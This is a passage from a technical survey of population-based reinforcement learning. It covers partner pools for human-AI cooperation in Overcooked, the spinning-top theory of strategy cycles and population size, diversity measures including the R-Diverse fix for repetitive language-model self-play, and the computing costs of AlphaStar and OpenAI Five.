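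Even without sabotage, low cross-play scores do not guarantee a useful pool. *Minimum Coverage Sets for Training Robust Ad Hoc Teamwork Agents* (2023) gives a counterexample with four corner cells where players can meet. Under LIPO's measure, a pool with one partner for each corner scores 36 − 48α, while a pool with two partners for each of two corners scores 40 − 40α, which is higher for every positive α. LIPO would therefore select the pool that leaves out two corners, and an agent trained on it could not work reliably with people who go to those corners.

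### Cheaper partners from a world model

Methods that minimise cross-play also need many practice games. According to Loo and colleagues, if a method records *b* games per training round and the pool holds *m* agents, LIPO needs *bm* games and CoMeDi needs *b*(*m* + 1). Each new partner therefore needs more games than the last. Each one also starts from random weights, even though the game has not changed.

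Loo and colleagues first train one self-play agent together with a world model, a network that predicts what will happen next from both players' actions. Later partners practise mostly in games that the world model simulates. Some of these games start from situations that came up in cross-play and continue with two copies of the same partner, which serves the same purpose as mixed play without recording extra games. In the landmark game, where they could use the exact rules instead of a learned model, the method reduced sabotage to 1%.

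In the Counter Circuit kitchen, the first agent needed 80 million steps of the real game and each later one only 4 million, so a pool of eight took 108 million. The number of games recorded per round no longer grows with the pool. These step counts exclude the computation for simulated games, and the saving depends on accurate predictions.

The same method worked with FCP, whose agents delivered 6.2 dishes a game with the world model and 6.0 without it. Agents trained with maximum-entropy pools did worse with the world model, falling from 6.3 dishes to 3.4. Loo and colleagues suspect that small errors in simulated situations distort the entropy bonus, which depends on the action probabilities of every earlier partner.

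### Generating partners

A third approach learns what players are like from recorded games, then invents new ones. *Learning to Cooperate with Humans using Generative Agents* (2024) does this with a method called GAMMA, which can learn from human games or from a simulated pool. Li, Shi and colleagues (2025), in *Modeling Latent Partner Strategies for Adaptive Zero-Shot Human-Agent Collaboration*, use a similar model. It learns by maximising

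$$\mathbb{E}_{z\sim q(z\mid\tau)}\big[\log p(a\mid z,o)\big] \;-\; \lambda\,D\big(q(z\mid\tau)\,\|\,p(z)\big).$$

One network, $q$, turns a stretch of recorded play $\tau$ into a short list of numbers $z$ that summarises the player's style. Another network, $p$, predicts the player's next actions $a$ from $z$ and the current situation $o$. The first term of the training objective rewards accurate predictions. The second keeps the styles close to a simple standard distribution, so that a new $z$ drawn from it is likely to produce a sensible player.

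GAMMA can create partners whose styles lie between those of recorded players, and can concentrate on styles close to those of human players. Li and colleagues instead sort the styles into clusters and train their agent to respond to each one. The agent compares its partner's moves with those expected from each cluster. It never rules out a cluster, so it can change its estimate of the partner's style if the partner switches strategy mid-game.

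PopGen starts from descriptions of players, whereas a learned model starts from the players in its data. Google's Gemini 3 Flash, a language model, receives an account of the game and proposes many kinds of player, such as an "onion-to-pot master". It picks the best of them and writes a short program for each. It then checks whether each program's play matches its description, and a second model, Gemini 3 Pro, suggests corrections.

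PopGen looks for variety in the descriptions, so two cooks that only carry onions count as similar even if they take different routes. Writing one program takes about eight seconds, compared with 48 minutes to train a network on a reward function written by a language model. The programs do not always behave as described, and in Overcooked the judge accepted 63% of their test games.

### Varying the kitchen instead

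All of these methods usually keep the kitchen fixed and vary the partner. Jha and colleagues did the opposite in 2025 with cross-environment cooperation. They trained a single self-play agent to maximise

$$\mathbb{E}_{m\sim\mathcal{M}}\big[S(\pi,\pi;m)\big],$$

its average score $S$ with its own copy over a large range of generated kitchens $m$. An agent that has to cope with a new kitchen in every game can't rely on a memorised route, so it has more reason to respond to what its partner is doing. The success of this agent with people fits Gessler and colleagues' view that Overcooked mostly tests how well agents cope with unfamiliar situations.

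Training in varied environments may not prepare an agent for new partners. Zhang and colleagues tested a cross-environment agent on a grid where two players must go to the same one of two goals. The agent coped well when they moved the goals, but its score dropped when they replaced its partner. With new goals and a new partner together, it scored about half as much as Zhang and colleagues' own agent. Choosing between two equally good goals is a matter of convention, and self-play can settle on an arbitrary rule that works on every map but that a new partner may not follow.

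Zhang and colleagues' method, published in November 2026, varies both the partners and the kitchens. They trained six partners by self-play across generated kitchens and kept early, middle and late checkpoints of each. They then trained a new agent with these 18 partners, again across generated kitchens. The agent also had to predict the next state of the game, which requires anticipating the partner's move. Jha and colleagues had earlier had little success combining varied partners and kitchens, and Zhang and colleagues' agent did clearly worse without the prediction task.

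The agent adjusts to its partner's skill. In one Coordination Ring situation, it holds an onion while the upper pot has two and the right-hand pot has one. With a skilled partner, it puts the onion in the nearer, right-hand pot and relies on the partner to add the last one. With a beginner, it tends to walk to the upper pot and finish that soup itself.

Its partners were no more varied than FCP's, measured by how much their actions differed (0.299 against 0.309). Its advantage over FCP therefore probably comes from the kitchens, the prediction task or the larger amount of training.

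### Results with simulated partners

In tests with simulated partners, the ranking often depends on who built them. Loo and colleagues trained the same kind of agent on three different pools, then tested each agent with new partners made by all three methods. These are the average numbers of dishes served across five kitchens:

| Test partners made by | Agent trained on LIPO's pool | Agent trained on CoMeDi's pool | Agent trained on the world-model pool |
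|---|---|---|---|
| LIPO | 5.7 | 5.3 | 4.9 |
| CoMeDi | 6.4 | 6.3 | 6.2 |
| World model | 4.9 | 3.8 | 6.6 |

The world-model agent had the highest average, but only because it did so well with its own kind of partner. The LIPO agent did best with the other two kinds.

Teiletche and colleagues tried to avoid this by hand-writing their test partners and not showing them to the language model. Across four games, the PopGen agent scored highest with 14 of the 16 partners. CoMeDi beat it with the other two, the cooks that only serve, by 141 points to 53 and 112 to 53. In Overcooked overall, PopGen averaged 121 points, CoMeDi 86, FCP 41 and the maximum-entropy method 34. The FCP and maximum-entropy scores varied across five runs by more than their averages, so their order means little.

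The ranking of methods can also change from one kitchen to another. Li and colleagues compared their agent with GAMMA and with a plain best response to a pool of partners. Their agent easily scored highest in three kitchens, but in Forced Coordination the plain best response scored 70, GAMMA 41 and their agent 28. They suggest that an agent built to accommodate many styles does worse where each cook has a single fixed job.

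Sheng and Paleja (2026), in *Beyond Partner Diversity*, reward training partners for actions that lead teammates to follow up, and steer the final agent towards high-scoring patterns of teamwork. For testing, they used a language model, GPT-5 mini, as the partner and prompted it to be agreeable, extraverted or neurotic. Their method averaged 187 points across three kitchens with teams of two and three, compared with 159 for GAMMA, 134 for the maximum-entropy method and 111 for FCP.

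### Results with people

| Study | People | Result |
|---|---|---|
| Sarkar and colleagues | 25 | CoMeDi scored 3.68 in Coordination Ring, the same method without mixed play 2.48, ADAP 2.24 and self-play 2.08 |
| Loo and colleagues | 40 | Agents trained on LIPO's, CoMeDi's and the world-model pool scored about the same |
| Li and colleagues | 119 | Their agent scored more than GAMMA and a plain best response |
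| Sheng and Paleja | 30 | Their agent beat the maximum-entropy method and GAMMA in some kitchens |
| Zhang and colleagues | 73 | Their agent scored more than FCP, the maximum-entropy method, CoMeDi, cross-environment cooperation and PACE, a method that rewards identifying the partner |

GAMMA also improved on agents trained with simulated pools or human data when people played with it. PopGen has no test with people yet.

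Zhang and colleagues' study has the widest comparison. Each participant played one short game with each of the six agents, in either Coordination Ring or Counter Circuit. The winning agent had never trained in those two kitchens, while FCP, CoMeDi, PACE and the maximum-entropy method each used a separate agent trained for each kitchen. Participants also found the winning agent more adaptable and less frustrating. But both kitchens are loops, where cooks have to agree on a direction, and the agents' ranking could differ in kitchens where the work divides naturally.

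Simulated and human tests disagree most clearly on GAMMA and the maximum-entropy method. Sheng and Paleja's version of GAMMA learned from a maximum-entropy pool, so comparing the two methods should show what generating extra partners adds. GAMMA scored 19% more than the maximum-entropy method with the language-model partners. But with ten people in the Pipeline kitchen, where onions have to pass through a long chain of steps, it scored 20% less, 174 points against 217. Ten teams of two people and one agent also did slightly worse with GAMMA in Forced Coordination, 423 against 435. The simulated average covers more kitchens than either human result, and Sheng and Paleja did not test whether the gaps between these two methods were statistically significant.

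The human studies also conflict on mixed play. Sarkar and colleagues found a large benefit from it, while Loo and colleagues found that people did about as well with the LIPO agent, which had trained without it. The two teams trained their final agents differently. Sarkar and colleagues' agent learned partly by imitating the pool, so it could have copied habits from the saboteurs, whereas Loo and colleagues' agent only had to play with them.

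People's habits may also explain why methods that score very differently in simulation score about the same with human partners. Sarkar and colleagues estimated which of CoMeDi's eight conventions each of their 25 participants followed most often. Twenty mostly followed the first, which ordinary self-play had found, three followed the eighth, and two followed the third. A simulated test that weights all eight equally would give five-eighths of the weight to the five conventions that none of these participants mainly used.

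## Population size, diversity and computing cost

The populations described so far range from three learners in an early Overcooked experiment to the almost 900 frozen agents in AlphaStar's league. More agents give a learner more strategies to practise against, but they also take more computing power. The number of agents a method needs depends on how many strategies of similar strength beat one another in cycles. Czarnecki and colleagues proposed that in most games people enjoy, the number of such strategies first rises and then falls as players get stronger.

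### The spinning top

"Real World Games Look Like Spinning Tops" represents a game's strategies as a spinning top, in which height is strength and width is the amount of cycling at that strength. The few strategies at the bottom lose to everything else. The many mediocre strategies in the middle each beat some of the others and lose to the rest. Only a few strategies are near the tip, where the more skilled player usually wins.

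Czarnecki and colleagues reason that people keep playing a game only if practice helps them beat less experienced players, and that players also want a choice of styles that can compete with one another. They expect differences in style to matter less and less among the best players.

"Real World Games Look Like Spinning Tops" proves the part about the wide middle. Players can send each other messages through their moves, and a game is *n*-bit communicative if each player can pass *n* bits to the other before a win or a loss becomes impossible. For any consistent table of which strategies beat which, with 2ⁿ strategies (rounded down to a whole number), such a game contains strategies that produce exactly that table.

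The proof constructs a set of numbered strategies. Each strategy encodes its own number in its early moves and reads its opponent's number from the opponent's moves. It then looks up in a fixed table which of the two should win, and both players play to produce that result. If the table has each strategy beat the next and the last beat the first, the game has a cycle as long as the number of strategies.

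- In tic-tac-toe each player can send 5.58 bits. Since 2^5.58 is just under 48, some 47 strategies form a cycle.
- In Go, each player can fill half of the board without any stones being captured, and the order in which a player fills 180 points carries more than 1,000 bits. Either player can still resign afterwards, so both results remain possible. Go therefore has a cycle of at least 2^1000 strategies, a number with 302 digits.
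- In rock-paper-scissors there is no time to send anything. The theorem promises only 2⁰ = 1 strategy, although the game has a cycle of three, so these figures are lower bounds.

Nobody would play the strategies in these cycles, since they spend the opening signalling instead of trying to win. But they show that collecting cycles for their own sake is useless, because there are far too many ways to lose to some opponent and a learner gains nothing from most of them.

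The narrow tip is a hypothesis supported by experiments but not proved. KataGo, a superhuman Go program, is part of a cycle with the exploiter that beats it, so at least in Go there is some cycling near the top.

### How large a population guarantees progress

Czarnecki and colleagues' exact result on population size applies to an idealised game whose strategies fall into layers. Every strategy in a layer beats every strategy in the layers below it, so cycles occur only within a layer. The layers get wider going down from layer 1, then narrower.

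Training keeps a population of fixed size. In each round, a new strategy that beats every current member replaces one of them. This process is certain to reach the top, however the new strategies are found, if the population is large enough:

- If some member is above the widest layer, the population must be at least as large as the strongest layer that any member occupies. (The paper calls this the "lowest" occupied layer because layer 1 is the strongest.)
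- If no member is above the widest layer, the population must be at least as large as the widest layer.

Suppose a game has rock, paper and scissors, which beat one another as usual, and a fourth move, dynamite, which beats all three. Dynamite is layer 1 and the other three moves are layer 2. A population of one is ordinary self-play. If its one member plays rock, the learner needs only to beat rock and may find paper. The next learner may find scissors, and the one after that rock. This cycle can continue forever, although dynamite would have won every time.

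If the population holds two moves and starts with two copies of rock, paper beats both copies and replaces one, leaving rock and paper. The next move has to beat both rock and paper. Scissors loses to rock, paper only draws with itself, and rock loses to paper, so the learner must find dynamite.

The theorem requires a population of three here because layer 2 has three moves, but two were enough. In general, a population about half the size of the layer is enough. A run could stay in a layer of *N* strategies forever only if each new strategy beat a population of *m* different strategies from that layer. Each pairing has at most one winner, so strategies in a group of *N* beat at most (*N* − 1)/2 of the others on average. If *m* is larger than that, the run must leave the layer. For a layer of 47, a population of 24 is enough.

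The theorem does not specify which member the newcomer replaces, but the choice matters. Suppose a population of two holds rock and a move that loses to everything. If paper replaces rock, scissors replaces paper and rock replaces scissors, the move that always loses stays forever while the other slot cycles through the same three moves. Replacing the oldest member prevents this, and Czarnecki and colleagues did so in their experiments.

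Engineers cannot calculate the right population size in practice, because measuring the layers would require searching the whole game tree, which would be enough to solve the game directly. The result does suggest why a good starting point reduces the number of agents needed. Imitating human players, as AlphaStar did, or searching ahead, as Go programs do, starts training at a higher skill level, where the population has fewer styles to cover.

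### Tests on real games

Real strategies do not fall into neat layers, so Czarnecki and colleagues group them into Nash clusters. The first cluster contains every strategy in the equilibrium mixture. They remove those strategies, find the equilibrium of the rest to get the second cluster, and repeat. If a population contains a whole cluster, any strategy that beats every member must come from a stronger cluster.

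"Real World Games Look Like Spinning Tops" collected about 1,000 agents for each of several small games, including Connect Four and Go on tiny boards. Most were search programs of different depths, some of which tried to lose. Simulated training began with a population of the weakest agents and repeatedly replaced its oldest member with the weakest agent that beat the population on average. Choosing the weakest such agent made the test deliberately hard.

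Training with small populations cycled among strategies in every game, but above a critical population size it reached the strongest agents in almost every game. A population of one was enough in an artificial game whose results followed Elo ratings exactly, while no population size helped in an artificial game that was purely cyclic.

Czarnecki and colleagues also analysed the payoff matrix of AlphaStar's 900 agents, which had the spinning-top shape too, but for a different reason. The early agents formed the narrow bottom because later ones had trained to beat them, not because any agent tried to lose. As they note, the matrix describes the agents that AlphaStar's training produced more than it describes StarCraft II.

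*Measuring the Non-Transitivity in Chess* (Sanjaya, Wang and Yang, 2021) repeated the analysis with games between people. It used two online databases containing more than a billion games in total, and sampled 120,000 games a month from the larger one, Lichess. It treated each narrow band of ratings as one strategy and averaged the results between two bands over games with both colours.

Cycles were most common between ratings of about 1300 and 1700, where most players are, and rarer above and below. In simulated training, populations of 50 or more rating bands reached the strongest bands. The Nash clusters were never much larger than 50.

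This evidence for the spinning top is weaker than it looks. A rating band mixes players with different styles, so the study cannot show whether one opening or plan beats another. When two bands had no games against each other, Sanjaya and colleagues filled in the result that Elo predicts, and Elo predictions can never form a cycle. Very strong and very weak players are rare, so more of their results probably came from the formula, which would make both ends of the top look thinner. Sanjaya and colleagues also suggest that players get stuck between 1300 and 1700 because there are so many counter-strategies to learn, but players would gather in the middle of the scale even if chess had no cycles.

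### When a different agent adds nothing

A population of 50 is not worth much if 40 members play alike. Balduzzi and colleagues proposed a measure called effective diversity, which counts only differences that affect results between good agents:

$$d = \sum_{i,j} p_i\,p_j\,\max(\phi_{ij},\,0).$$

Here $\phi_{ij}$ is agent *i*'s average result against agent *j*, from −1 to 1, and $p_i$ is agent *i*'s share of the population's equilibrium mixture. The sum measures how heavily the agents in that mixture beat one another.

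| Population | Equilibrium shares | Effective diversity |
|---|---|---|
| Rock, paper, scissors | 1/3 each | 1/3 |
| The same, but each wins only 75% of the time | 1/3 each | 1/6 |
| Rock, paper and two copies of scissors | 1/3, 1/3, 1/6, 1/6 | 1/3 |
| Rock, paper, scissors, dynamite | All on dynamite | 0 |

Adding a second copy of scissors to a population of rock, paper and scissors agents changes nothing. Neither does adding an agent that plays rock half the time and paper the other half, because its results are the average of those two agents' results. Balduzzi and colleagues call such agents redundant. An agent that loses to every other agent in a new way also adds nothing, because it has zero probability in the equilibrium.

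Balduzzi and colleagues turned their diversity measure into a training method, a variant of PSRO. Each agent in the equilibrium mixture trains against the members that it beats or ties with, so rock learns to beat scissors more reliably. If rock trained against paper instead, it would become more like scissors, and the population would lose variety. The aim was a population that covered as many ways of winning as possible. AlphaStar was meant to produce a few agents that could beat everyone, so it did the opposite and gave its main agents the opponents that beat them most often.

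The method was tested on two games about dividing resources. In one, Colonel Blotto, players spread ten coins over three areas, and the higher bid wins each area. Given the same number of training runs, the method beat self-play, ordinary PSRO and fictitious play in both games. However, self-play did slightly better than ordinary PSRO and fictitious play in Blotto when its old agents were counted as a population, so keeping past agents may provide much of the benefit.

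Blotto is also a favourable test for diversity because, as Czarnecki and colleagues found, its clusters keep growing as strategies get stronger. A strong Blotto player therefore needs many styles, which may not be true in chess. The method can also fill a population with narrow specialists if every agent has a weakness that only one other agent exploits.

Liu and colleagues compared later diversity measures and divided them into two kinds. Measures of behavioural diversity compare what agents do, including which situations they reach and how they act there. Measures of response diversity, such as effective diversity, compare agents' results against a set of opponents.

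Liu and colleagues' own response measure is the squared distance between a new agent's results and the nearest mixture of existing agents' results. Suppose the existing agents are rock and paper, and the opponents are also rock and paper. Against rock and paper in that order, rock scores (0, −1), paper scores (1, 0) and scissors scores (−1, 1). The nearest mixture to scissors is half rock and half paper, which scores (0.5, −0.5), so the squared distance is 1.5² + 1.5² = 4.5. A new agent that plays this mixture has a distance of zero.

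Behavioural measures, such as the diversity bonuses for cooperative partners, can reward an agent for reaching the same result by a different route. Response measures cannot detect a new strategy that affects none of the present opponents, even if it would affect a future one. Liu and colleagues rewarded diversity on both kinds of measure, and their populations were the hardest to exploit in two small games and had the largest goal difference in a simulated football game.

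### False diversity in language-model self-play

A training program can also meet its diversity target while variety is shrinking. *R-Diverse* (Li, He and colleagues, 2026) found this in R-Zero, a system in which two copies of a language model improve together. One copy, the Challenger, writes maths questions, and the other, the Solver, learns to answer them. The Challenger gets the highest reward for questions on which the Solver's answers agree about half the time, and is penalised for questions worded like others in the same batch.

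That penalty kept falling over five rounds, which suggested that the questions were becoming more varied. Li and colleagues then used another model, GPT-4o, to check whether each new question was equivalent to one of its closest matches from earlier rounds. But the share of repeats rose from 71% to 84%.

The penalty missed two kinds of repetition. It compared questions only within a batch, so the Challenger could repeat questions from earlier rounds, much as self-play in rock-paper-scissors returns to rock after scissors. It also compared wording, so a puzzle about chickens and rabbits and one about cars and wheels counted as different, even though the same steps solve both.

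R-Diverse addresses both. A memory stores questions from all past rounds, and the system penalises the Challenger for new questions that resemble them. To measure this resemblance, the system has another model rewrite each question as a short program that would solve it, leaving out the story, and then checks how similar the programs are. About 30% of the Solver's training questions come from the memory, so that it keeps practising old skills.

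With these changes, the share of repeats fell from 59% to 53% over the five rounds. On seven maths tests, a four-billion-parameter model trained with R-Zero averaged 49.1% after three rounds but only 42.9% after five, about where it had started. With R-Diverse it reached 52.6% after five rounds. This fell to 49.6% without the penalty for resembling past questions, and to 50.5% without the comparison of programs.

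More than half of the questions were still repeats, so R-Diverse slowed the narrowing without producing a varied set. Rewriting questions as programs also suits maths better than subjects without clear solution steps. Tencent's first StarCraft II league narrowed too, and its engineers noticed this by checking which units the agents built.

### What the large runs cost

A learner uses far more computing than a frozen agent because it needs a steady supply of new games and chips to process them, while a frozen agent only has to choose moves when another agent plays against it. AlphaStar had 12 learners and almost 900 frozen agents, and the learners account for nearly all of the computing.

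Each of the league's 12 learners used 32 of Google's TPUs for 44 days, according to Vinyals and colleagues, counting each eight-core device as one TPU. The total is 12 × 32 × 44 = 16,896 TPU-days. Half of the TPUs did the learning, and the other half chose moves in games in progress. Each learner had 16,000 games running at once, so the league had 192,000.

Only three of the 12 learners were main agents, so the nine exploiters took three-quarters of the TPU time, or 12,672 TPU-days.

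The two Tencent leagues used fewer chips, but they trained for only one race on one map. The figures below are calculated from the hardware and the length of each run.

| League | Chip time | Processor time (core-days) | Steps processed by a main agent | Chip-days per frozen agent |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| AlphaStar | 16,896 TPU-days | 2.2 million | 175–190 billion | 19 |
| ROA-Star | 12,800 GPU-days | 920,000 | about 44 billion | 17 |
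| TStarBot-X | 9,504 GPU-days | 416,000 | about 11 billion | 81 |

A TPU-day and a GPU-day are different amounts of computing, so the first column gives only a rough comparison. The number of steps is a better guide to how much a main agent practised.

OpenAI reported its computing in petaflop/s-days, each equal to 10¹⁵ calculations a second for a whole day. Berner and colleagues estimate that OpenAI Five had used 770 ± 50 petaflop/s-days by the time it beat the world champions. That figure covers only the GPUs that updated the network, which made up about 30% of the cost. GPUs that chose moves accounted for another 30%, processors that ran the games for 30%, and everything else for 10%. The total cost was therefore a little over three times the cost of the GPUs that updated the network.

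There is no fair way to convert between the AlphaStar and OpenAI Five figures, because TPU-days measure how long chips were in use, while OpenAI counted calculations in petaflop/s-days, and only those for learning. Rerun, the second Dota agent, used 150 ± 5 petaflop/s-days. A league of twelve learners that size would have used an estimated 1,800, more than twice as much as OpenAI Five.

The computing cost of the smaller population methods is naturally measured in steps of practice. Each Capture the Flag agent played about 450,000 games of 4,500 steps, or 2 billion steps. The 30 agents that Jaderberg and colleagues trained took about 61 billion steps in total, although one match supplied experience to four agents at once. Fictitious co-play needs 32 billion steps to train its pool of 32 partners before the final agent starts training. The 32 runs never interact, so a laboratory with few machines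 can do them one after another.

League-style training can also be cheap when the game is fast to simulate. The drone-racing policy needed only about 1.1 GPU-days.

### The cost of comparing agents

Frozen agents require a lot of computing when a method needs each one's win rate against every other. A full payoff matrix for 900 agents has 900 × 899 / 2 = 404,550 pairings. Measuring a win rate to within five percentage points takes about 400 games, so the whole matrix would take about 160 million games. At ten minutes a game, AlphaStar's 192,000 simultaneous games would take nearly six days to fill it. Balduzzi and colleagues left this computation out when they compared training methods, which was reasonable for their small populations but would not be for a large league.

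AlphaStar's league did not need to estimate most of the payoff matrix, because prioritized fictitious self-play (PFSP) uses only each learner's own row. For 12 learners, that is about 10,800 pairings, or under 3% of the matrix. Training games already supplied many of these results, and separate processors played extra games to fill gaps. The estimates had to be updated continually because the learners kept changing.

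Another way to play fewer games is to play a sample of the pairings and predict the rest. Balduzzi and colleagues found that one or two numbers per agent could describe the payoff matrices of several 40-agent populations. If that held for 900 agents, a rating plus two numbers for each agent's place in rock-paper-scissors cycles would take 2,700 numbers, instead of one for each of the 404,550 pairings. Balduzzi, Tuyls and colleagues had suggested extending Elo in this way in 2018. This kind of prediction works best for ordinary agents. If an exploiter beats a single main agent with a trick that works on no other agent, a model fitted to the other results will probably miss that win, even though it is the kind of result a league is meant to find.

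### Sharing networks and machines

Training each new agent from scratch wastes effort. For example, every StarCraft agent has to learn to gather resources, whatever its strategy. NeuPL (neural population learning) stores a whole population in one network. The network receives an extra input that describes the mixture of opponents it should beat, and it plays a different strategy for each description. Skills learned for one strategy are available to all the others.

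In the Goofspiel test described earlier, a version of NeuPL led early on but Global PSRO later overtook it, so sharing weights helped most when training time was short. However, agents that share weights may also share blind spots, and would then fail to exploit those weaknesses in one another.

Separate agents can share a machine instead. A GPU can process several small networks in one operation, so a population of them may take little longer to train than a single agent. For larger models, the members can be small adapters on a shared base model, as in PopuLoRA. Sharing a machine does not help with a network like OpenAI Five's, which had 159 million parameters and trained on up to 1,536 GPUs at once.

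Neither approach reduces the computation needed to play the games. AlphaStar used half of its TPUs and all of its 50,400 processor cores to play StarCraft, and a shared network would still have to play against opponents. Both approaches save the most computation in games that run quickly, where learning takes most of the time.

Leagues can also stop using agents that no longer help the others improve. PFSP's hard weighting does this automatically. Czarnecki and colleagues expect the number of styles that a population must cover to fall as its agents get stronger, so a league could begin with many learners and train fewer later. A retired strategy may become effective again if the main agents forget how to beat it, so it makes sense to keep the frozen copies, which take little storage, and test the main agents against them occasionally.
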